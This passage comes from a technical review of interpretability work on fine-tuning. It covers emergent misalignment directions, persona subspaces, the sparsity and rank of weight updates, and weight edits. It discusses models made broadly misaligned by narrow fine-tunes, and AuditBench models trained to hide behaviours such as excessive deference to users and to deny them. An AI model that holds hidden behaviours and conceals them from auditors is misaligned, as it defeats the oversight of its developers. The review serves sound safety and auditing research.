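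The random adapters show that the similarity is not an automatic result of low-rank fine-tuning. They can't show that it comes from misalignment, because the three datasets also share a format in which a user asks for advice and the model gives it. Adapters trained on good advice would have been a more informative comparison.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the model that produce the shift. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice and estimated a misalignment direction for each fine-tune from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards that direction.

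Of 368 candidate heads, three were among the top five in all three models. Three random sets of five would share about 0.001 heads on average (368 × (5/368)³). More overlap than this is expected, however, because some heads have a large effect whatever the training data, and the researchers used the same pairs of answers for every model. A test of behaviour is therefore more convincing. The researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs and measured the misalignment rate, in per cent.

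| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The chosen heads did better than all ten random sets for each model, although the test used only nine prompts. Swapping the three shared heads between fine-tuned models also preserved much of their effect on which answers the models preferred, so the fine-tunes share some of their mechanism as well as a direction. Much of the medical model's misalignment remained after the replacement, so these heads are not its only source.

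### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf's main experiments used directions found before any bad fine-tuning. The original model wrote neutral answers to questions about medicine, finance, sport and code. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the prompt.

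A singular value decomposition of these differences gave up to four directions at each of three layers. All the combinations of a layer's directions form a subspace. Subspaces calculated separately for the four subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random ones would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120). The directions common to all four subjects overlapped by only 0.18 with directions for writing style, so they do not simply represent a reckless tone.

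Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the projection is

```
h  →  h − Q Qᵀh
```

When it removes a single direction, the projection is the directional ablation that Arditi and colleagues used on refusal. During training, it also stops gradients from flowing back through the removed directions. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the model learned while those directions were removed.

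Another experiment used a model with no fine-tuning and added only the leading direction at each of the three layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Intervention | Before | Chosen directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Removed only after fine-tuning | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |
| Added to the original model | 0.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |

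Adding the directions more strongly produced more misaligned answers. At a strength of 10 per cent of the typical activation's length, no answers were misaligned. The share rose to 5.6 per cent at a strength of 20 per cent, and to the 45.4 per cent in the table at a strength of 30 per cent. At that strength, 98 per cent of the answers were still coherent, but at a strength of 50 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent were.

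Removing the subspace during training also worked with the extreme-sports data, and almost no misalignment appeared after a second pass through the financial data. The removal still worked when Nadaf first took out the part of the subspace that overlapped with a direction for the model's usual assistant character. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also reduced misalignment with a similar removal at two other model sizes.

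Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment (95 per cent interval: 17 to 52 per cent). Nadaf could not tell whether the fine-tuned model has other ways to produce misaligned answers or whether removal at this stage is a weaker intervention. Blocking the same subspace in the weight updates had almost no effect, and later edits to the weights did not remove the misalignment either (see next section).

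### What the removal experiment leaves open

Nadaf removed up to four directions at each of three layers, so the removal result does not identify a single direction. The addition experiment comes closer, but it used one direction at each of three layers, and these may differ. It shows that these directions are enough to cause misalignment, but not that any one of them is necessary.

Removing random directions is also an imperfect control, because it changes the activations less than removing the persona directions does. Four random directions among 5,120 would contain about 0.08 per cent of an activation's squared length, and the persona directions contain much more. A fairer control would remove other directions that contain as much of the squared length as the persona directions, but Nadaf did not run one. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and used it for all three training runs.

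A more serious problem is that the models also lost the narrow behaviour. Normally fine-tuned models gave reckless financial advice in 90.2 per cent of scored answers, while those trained without the subspace never did. Removing the subspace may therefore have stopped the models from learning the dataset at all, in which case the result would not show that the subspace specifically controls how bad behaviour spreads.

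Nadaf scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, so an intervention that raises alignment everywhere must lower the score for the narrow behaviour. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behaviour under the same projection, but the shared scale would make that likely too. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray a reckless character when asked. If it could not, the projection removed the model's ability to represent such characters, and misalignment was only one of the behaviours that depended on that ability.

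### Data that do not share the direction

Li and colleagues tested whether the shared direction extends beyond advice. They calculated a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tunes of Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5 32B. Some of the datasets had the same content in a different format, such as medical advice rewritten as the output of a computer program. The table gives the average cosine similarity between pairs of directions.

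| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | The same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | The unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

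Conversational datasets produced similar directions even when their subjects had little in common. The similarity was 0.80 between the directions for medical advice and unpopular tastes, but only 0.46 between those for the same medical advice in two formats. The direction therefore depends on the format of the training data as well as its content, which weakens the evidence from three datasets that all contain advice.

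Some of the low similarities may be due to noise. Changing the format lowered misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, and a model that gives fewer misaligned answers provides less data for estimating a direction. But a noisy direction should behave much like a random one, and the insecure-code direction did not. When Li and colleagues removed it from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, the model's misalignment rate rose from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent. Removing a direction that reduces misalignment in one fine-tune can therefore increase it in another.

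They also found that misalignment was strongest on questions that resembled the training data. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the distance between its activation in the original model and the average activation of the training prompts. Across 12 fine-tunes, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each fine-tune. Both choices make the correlation look stronger.

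The earlier analysis of gradients predicts this pattern for a read direction close to the average training input. Prompting models to act evil produced no consistent relationship with distance, so fine-tuning is not equivalent to this kind of prompting. In related evidence, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that activations from before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions would later receive misaligned answers, and that activation shifts on training prompts had moderate to high overlap with those on test prompts.

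### Why the task matters

A prompt's task affects misalignment more than its subject does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination and tested it on all 12.

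Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks, and it was usually strongest on the task used in training. It spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because the model tells the user what to do in both. An artificial language with adjustable similarity between subjects and between tasks showed the same pattern.

The task that showed the most misalignment tended to change with the training task. Differences between prompts cannot explain this on their own. Some prompts allow harmful answers more readily than others. A request for investment advice can receive a plausible but ruinous reply, whereas a harmful summary of a mathematics passage would probably be incoherent. The same push along a single direction could therefore affect advice more than summaries, but it should do so whichever task the model was trained on. So either the strength of the push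 must depend on the input, or different fine-tunes must use partly different directions.

Reversing misalignment depended much less on the task. In most cases, training on good answers from any of the 12 combinations reduced the rate to almost zero. Similarly, Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1 per cent with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent, even though the misalignment came from code. The simplest explanation is that all these models share something that good data can switch off, but good data might also work by strengthening ordinary assistant behaviour, as the suppressed features in Llama and Gemma did.

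### The replication dispute

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust these effects are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage reproduced the basic effect, emergent misalignment. About 40 safe examples then appeared to remove it, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

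The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar and conclude that the apparent rapid realignment then largely disappears. The clearest change they describe is that the model lost its apparent immunity to further bad data, so risky advice could make it misaligned again. Nadaf replies that the length difference was in the safe answers they had generated themselves, not in the datasets that first produced emergent misalignment.

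The result is a good reason to check answer length whenever a small amount of data seems to realign a misaligned model. It doesn't show that length explains the realignment in GPT-4o or in the 12-way comparison, which used different data. It also doesn't cast doubt on the evidence for the initial misalignment.

Rao and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that the weights of a rank-one adapter turn sharply when misalignment appears. They compared each adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five. One sharp turn, at about step 200, did not coincide with a change in behaviour. In later stages, the measure rose and fell whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

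This is evidence against using turns in the adapter's weights to detect misalignment. It does not test for a shared activation direction, because the weights can turn during training without changing the direction in which the trained adapter moves activations. Nadaf notes that the comparison is also purely correlational. Rao and colleagues used one model and mainly one dataset, and did not add or remove any activation directions.

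### One direction, one subspace or several features

A single direction can cause emergent misalignment, but it is a poor description of what fine-tuning does. Several different directions can cause it in the same model, and the direction from one fine-tune can make another worse. A single subspace better describes the three advice fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, provided that removing it during training did not simply stop the model from learning. However, Nadaf did not remove the subspace while training on insecure code, the case where a shared structure is most in doubt.

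"Several features" fits the evidence as a whole best. A simple example shows how fine-tunes could share a feature and still have either similar or very different overall directions. Suppose the three coordinates below represent a villainous persona, sarcasm and a code-like format:

```
Medical advice:      (3, 1, 0)
Financial advice:    (3, 2, 0)
Insecure code:       (1, 0, 5)
```

The two advice shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although one contains twice as much sarcasm as the other. The medical and code shifts both strengthen the villainous persona, but their similarity is only 0.19. A shared component like this could explain why OpenAI found one latent that was more active in every misaligned model, while the similarities in Olmo were near zero. The two studies used different models and methods, so the example shows only that their results are compatible.

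Misaligned behaviour also varies too much for one score to describe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. A direction that lowers the overall rate may therefore leave some of those behaviours unchanged, and a test that reports only the overall rate would not show this.

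## What the changed weights show when counted and edited

Most of the misalignment studies looked for a shared direction in activations. Researchers can also study the fine-tuning update directly by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. They have counted how many weights changed, measured the rank of the update, and deleted parts of it to see how the model's behavior changes.

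### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They defined reinforcement learning broadly, including methods such as DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Counting two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, they found that between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

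The updates also had nearly full rank. In the four models with reported ranks, the average was 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum. An update can be both sparse and full rank, as the diagonal matrix in the first section showed. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, random changes to 5 per cent of the entries would almost certainly have full rank.

These results seem to rule out a dense, rank-one update for reinforcement learning, because the updates are sparse and full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adjusts a small subnetwork. When they repeated the training and allowed only that subnetwork to change, the new models scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on average than the originally trained models, and more than 90 per cent of their weights matched.

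How many weights change seems to depend more on the training text than on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only 7 or 8 per cent. A model that already gives the training text a high probability has less to learn from it, so its weights move less.

### How rounding affects both counts

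All these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart, and rounding normally erases any change smaller than half that gap. This limit is about 0.00006 for a weight of 0.02 and about 0.000008 for a weight of 0.002.

Rounding can therefore make a dense rank-one update look sparse and high-rank. In this invented example, training adds 0.00003 to every weight, and the small weights lie on the diagonal:

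```
Original weights            True change         Stored change
                            (× 0.00001)         (× 0.00001)

0.002   0.02    0.02         3   3   3           3   0   0
0.02    0.002   0.02         3   3   3           0   3   0
0.02    0.02    0.002        3   3   3           0   0   3
```

The true change has rank one and alters all nine weights, but the stored change has rank three and alters only three. With the same pattern in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the stored change would have rank 4,096, and 99.98 per cent of the weights would appear unchanged.

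Several studies have measured how rounding affects sparsity. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which accumulates small changes, and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of up to seven billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same. At their learning rate of 0.000003, Adam would have to move a weight of 0.02 in the same direction for about 20 steps before its rounded value changed.

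Other measurements gave similar results. In a model with 30 billion parameters, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that each step changed more than 99.4 per cent of the 32-bit weights but less than 1 per cent of the rounded weights. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that only 1.27 per cent of the one-step changes in Qwen3-8B survived rounding.

These figures cover single steps, and small changes can add up over a whole run. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore ran the same training entirely in 32-bit precision. The models performed equally well, but their updates were no longer sparse. Low precision can also make supervised fine-tuning look sparse. When Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned small models with their weights stored in bfloat16, 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed. With 32-bit storage, at most 0.001 per cent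 stayed the same.

The tolerance also affects the count. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 would miss a weight doubling from 0.000001 to 0.000002. They recounted with a tolerance proportional to each weight, which detects every change in the stored value. By this count, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore real, but it mostly reflects how far the weights move. When they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared.

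Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity but doesn't fully explain it, because separate training runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five models trained from one starting point with different data and methods. In the query matrix of one attention layer, 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. Rounding could produce some of this agreement, since all five runs started with the same small weights, and changes to small weights are the most likely to survive rounding. The changes did indeed fall on small weights more often than chance would predict.

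Another of their experiments supports the earlier argument about rotation. They rotated the coordinates inside an attention layer of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the layer computes, then trained the model. In that layer, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the layers they hadn't rotated. They conclude that the structure of the original weights steers the training. However, a rotation also changes which weights are small and how Adam updates them, which could explain the result instead. Either way, the set of changed weights depends on the coordinates as well as on what the model learns.

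Rounding can also inflate the measured rank. Altaf simulated the rounding error in published models and counted how many components of each update were stronger than that error could produce. In the final reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 92 per cent of the possible components passed a simple threshold, but only 3 per cent were stronger than the simulated error. In most of the other models, more than 90 per cent were stronger than the simulated error, so rounding was a minor problem there. Rounding can't be the only cause of high rank, because Altaf's own 32-bit updates also had a high rank by the simple threshold.

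### A few strong components and a long tail

A count of components treats weak and strong ones equally. Stable rank gives more importance to the strong ones by dividing the total squared strength of all the components by the squared strength of the strongest. An update with one component of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1 has a rank of 100, but its stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or 1.99.

Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as a pure-noise baseline for both measures. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning of all its weights. The first two columns give percentages of the maximum rank, and the first counts every component at least 1 per cent as strong as the strongest one. The last column gives the percentage of the total squared strength that comes from the strongest component.

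| Matrix | Components counted | Stable rank | Strongest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instruction tuning | 97.3 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| Update from Wikipedia text | 97.2 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Update from Wikipedia text with scrambled words | 94.1 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Update from DPO | 96.6 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Update from DPO with half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Original weights | 97.6 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
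| Noise | 99.6 | 43.6 | 0.6 |

Every update looks almost like noise by the count, but the updates are far more concentrated than noise when measured by stable rank, and more concentrated than the original weights. They are still far from rank one, since the strongest component of the instruction-tuning update holds only 4.2 per cent of the squared strength.

A concentrated update does not show that a model has learned one clear behaviour. Scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, gave the most concentrated update. Randomly swapping half the labels in a DPO run removes any consistent preference, and the resulting model chose the preferred answer only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after normal DPO training. Yet the two runs produced updates of almost the same size and shape. Their 16 strongest write directions overlapped by 0.27 on a scale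 from 0 to 1, about as much as those of two normal runs with different seeds (0.28). The learned preferences therefore account for very little of what is visible in the update.

The strengths of the components also do not determine what an update does. Altaf took the real post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B, kept all its strengths and replaced its directions with random ones, so the two updates have identical ranks by every measure. Adding the random version to the base model cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 59.5 to 5.8 per cent. Adding the real update produces the instruct model, which scores 64.5 per cent with its own prompt format.

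Density and stable rank can also change independently during training. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) tracked two runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the supervised fine-tuning run, the share of unchanged weights fell from 43 to 29 per cent, and the median stable rank rose from 14.9 to 27.6. The other run used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token of the student's own text. The share of unchanged weights fell from 76 to 70 per cent, but the stable rank stayed between 6.2 and 6.8, so the update changed more weights without spreading over more directions.

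### What the strongest component can do

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the strongest component of each matrix's update is enough on its own. They kept only that component, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the original model. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered on average 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning problems. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed more components.

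The figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it overstates how much of the improvement remains. If training raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent and the reduced model scores 79.2, it has 99 per cent of the trained model's accuracy but 96 per cent of the improvement. The result is still strong evidence that most of a high-rank update can be unnecessary for the tested skill. It does not identify a single direction, because every matrix keeps its own component. Several of the weaker components also improved reasoning considerably when Cai and colleagues tested them alone.

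The same truncation can help auditors find behaviour that a model has learned to hide. AuditBench is a set of 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. Its developers trained each model to have one of these behaviours and then not to admit it. All the models use low-rank adapters. In one adapter that researchers examined closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

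The researchers cut every adapter to rank one, asked the resulting models about their unusual habits, and gave the answers to another language model, which had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It guessed correctly in 85 to 98 per cent of trials when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 18 to 38 per cent when they had learned it from example conversations.

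One possible explanation is that the strongest component holds the hidden behaviour and weaker ones hold the training to conceal it. This is unproven, and there is no general reason why training should separate behaviours this way. Singular value decomposition produces perpendicular components even when the learned behaviours are not perpendicular. The models trained on documents were also much more likely to admit their behaviour before the concealment training (59 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent), so weakening that training alone could explain the difference. In a separate model with 52 hidden biases, the rank-one version revealed none, and the rank-two and rank-three versions revealed three each.

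Truncation also makes the update smaller, and that alone can change behaviour. Altaf found that shrinking the whole update to Qwen3-0.6B by about a quarter raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 62.3 to 65.8 per cent. Two edits that shrank only the weaker components helped less or not at all. To show that the strongest component is special, researchers should therefore compare truncation with shrinking every component equally.

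Results from adapters may not carry over to full fine-tuning either. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that low-rank adapters add strong new directions to the weight matrices, which they call intruder dimensions, and that full fine-tuning does not. A hidden behaviour might be harder to isolate without these directions.

### Subtracting opposed fine-tunes

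Another way to isolate a behaviour is to fine-tune two copies of a model, one to show the behaviour and one to show its opposite, and subtract their weights. Suppose both copies learn the same answer format, which changes the weights by C, while flattery changes them by T and its opposite by −T. Then

```
(W + C + T) − (W + C − T)  =  2T
```

The format cancels approximately, and the behaviour remains, along with any other difference between the two datasets, such as answer length.

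Researchers have added multiples of the difference in weights between two opposite fine-tunes to a model to make it more or less flattering. On questions unlike the training data, this changed the content of the answers more reliably than a steering vector, which mainly changed their tone. They also compared the difference between an "evil" and a good fine-tune with the updates from other training runs. With a few exceptions, updates that caused emergent misalignment were more similar to this difference than harmless updates were. Developers could use this comparison to notice a problem without finding a prompt that triggers it.

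The difference specifies a change to every matrix in the model, and subtracting two adapters of rank r can give a change of rank up to 2r in each matrix. This difference is often called a direction in weight space, which is not the same as a direction in activation space. As with TinyLoRA, controlling a behaviour with one number doesn't show that the behaviour depends on a single feature.

### Editing misalignment out of the weights

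Nadaf tried to remove emergent misalignment from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using the persona directions found in its activations. Removing those directions from the activations throughout training had prevented the misalignment, but editing the weights worked much less well.

While fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, Nadaf stopped the weights from learning to write along the persona directions by projecting those directions out of the gradient for the matrices that write to the residual stream. The misalignment rate was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the projection, and the model still learned to give risky advice. Only two types of matrix were trainable in this test, compared with seven in the activation experiments, so the two projections were applied under different conditions. Keeping only the part of the gradient along the persona directions gave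 a misalignment rate of 11.5 per cent. Writing along these directions can therefore cause some misalignment but isn't necessary for it.

Nadaf also edited three finished fine-tunes by subtracting the part of each update that wrote along the persona directions. This part made up 0.3 per cent of the update by Frobenius mass, a measure of the total size of its entries. Subtracting it did not selectively reduce misalignment in any of the models, and where it had a detectable effect, it weakened the narrow behaviour more than the broad one. This suggests that the misalignment came from elsewhere in the update. The part's small size would not be enough to show this, since the DPO comparison suggests that most of an update can be irrelevant to the behaviour of interest.

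A third edit projected the persona directions out of the output matrices, as weight orthogonalization does for refusal. Nadaf then added the persona directions to the edited model's activations at increasing strengths. Misaligned answers started to become more likely at a strength of 0.15, as in the unedited model, and then increased slightly faster than in that model. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the edit had not removed the disposition. But even an edit that completely stopped the model from writing along the persona directions could fail this test, because adding a direction to the activations bypasses the edited matrices, and the edit left the matrices that read from the residual stream unchanged.

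Nadaf found more convincing evidence by extracting the persona directions again from the edited model. About 97 per cent of what they contained lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear. If the edit had removed that subspace from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, as the refusal edit of Arditi and colleagues does, the activations could not have contained it. So at least one of those matrices must still have been able to write to it.

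### Affecting a direction without writing along it

An update can strengthen a direction in later activations even if the update itself has no component along it. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the persona direction is (0, 1). Layer 2 reads the first coordinate and adds twice its value to the second. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, so that it adds an extra 1 to the first coordinate:

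```
                         Before         After
Stream after layer 1     (1, 0)         (2, 0)
Layer 2 adds             (0, 2)         (0, 4)
Stream after layer 2     (1, 2)         (2, 4)
```

The persona coordinate doubles from 2 to 4, although the update writes only along (1, 0). Subtracting the update's component along the persona direction would change nothing, because that component is zero. Removing the persona direction from the activations after layer 2 would eliminate the effect, whichever layer caused it. This could explain why Nadaf's projection worked on activations but failed on weights.

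The same example shows why projecting the gradient has so little effect. The final persona coordinate is twice the first coordinate after layer 1, plus the second. Layer 1 therefore raises it most efficiently by writing along (2, 1), which adds 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Projecting out the persona direction leaves (2, 0), which still adds 4, so training keeps 80 per cent of the effect without writing along the persona direction. In a model with 48 layers, an early matrix has many such indirect ways to raise the persona coordinate.

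In this example, an edit to layer 1 should target (2, 1) instead of (0, 1). We get (2, 1) by tracing the persona direction backwards through layer 2, as training does when it calculates a gradient. Nadaf calls the equivalent in a real model the functional pullback, but did not build it. In all three attempts to edit finished models, including one that tried to separate misalignment from the ability to portray a bad character, Nadaf copied the directions from the activations straight into the output matrices. Nadaf reports that the resulting weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance.

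The updates of the three published fine-tunes share eight weight directions, which Nadaf calls the write core, and are about a hundred times more concentrated there than chance would predict. But Nadaf did not try removing the write core from a finished model. Preventing a model from changing its weights along these directions during training reduced a measure of how strongly it preferred misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, though the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent. The restriction also weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, from 9.31 to 3.50 on a similar scale, while the score was 9.56 when random directions were restricted. The failed edits therefore show that one way of choosing weight directions doesn't work, but better-chosen directions might.

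### Neurons and rank-one components as units

Counting changed weights is more informative when each coordinate has a meaning. Coordinates in the residual stream may not have one, but inside an MLP layer each coordinate is a neuron. An update b aᵀ to the layer's output matrix adds a multiple of b to each neuron's output weights, and the entries of a are those multiples. If only three entries of a are large, the update acts mainly through three neurons, and we could interpret the read direction a by finding out what those neurons respond to.

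This would help only if single neurons have clear meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, argues that most do, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main role, if positive and negative activations count separately. A month later, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a single neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

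If these findings hold more widely, researchers should count the neurons an update affects as well as the individual weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning concentrates changes on a few key neurons, mostly in the middle layers, but Mukherjee and colleagues found similarly sparse updates in nearly all layers.

Even if each neuron represents one concept, not every fine-tune would be simple. A concept may involve thousands of neurons, and an update that changes the concept may have to alter all of them. A feature direction would then describe the change more briefly than a list of neurons.

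Parameter decomposition looks for meaningful units in the weights without assuming that they are neurons. It rewrites each matrix as a sum of rank-one components plus a small remainder. Unlike singular value decomposition, it trains the components so that as few as possible are needed for any given token. The others must be dispensable even when an adversary chooses which of them to remove.

In a language model with 67 million parameters, researchers used such components to remove the model's ability to predict German text. They first picked 16 components that seemed related to German and trained only a multiplier for each. This also damaged predictions of French, Spanish and Italian, because most of the components responded to foreign languages in general, according to labels based on the text that activated them. Only one component's label mentioned German alone. Training that component's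 multiplier, a single number, on about four German tokens reduced predictions of German to chance, with little damage to English. Rank-one adapters needed about 32 tokens.

The comparison favours the component, because the decomposition and the labels had already used a large amount of German text. The experiment also only suppressed an existing ability of a tiny model. But the choice of component clearly mattered. A rank-one adapter trained on the same matrix still badly damaged the other languages, whereas changing the one multiplier barely affected French and Spanish. That change did harm Italian, so even this component was probably not specific to German.
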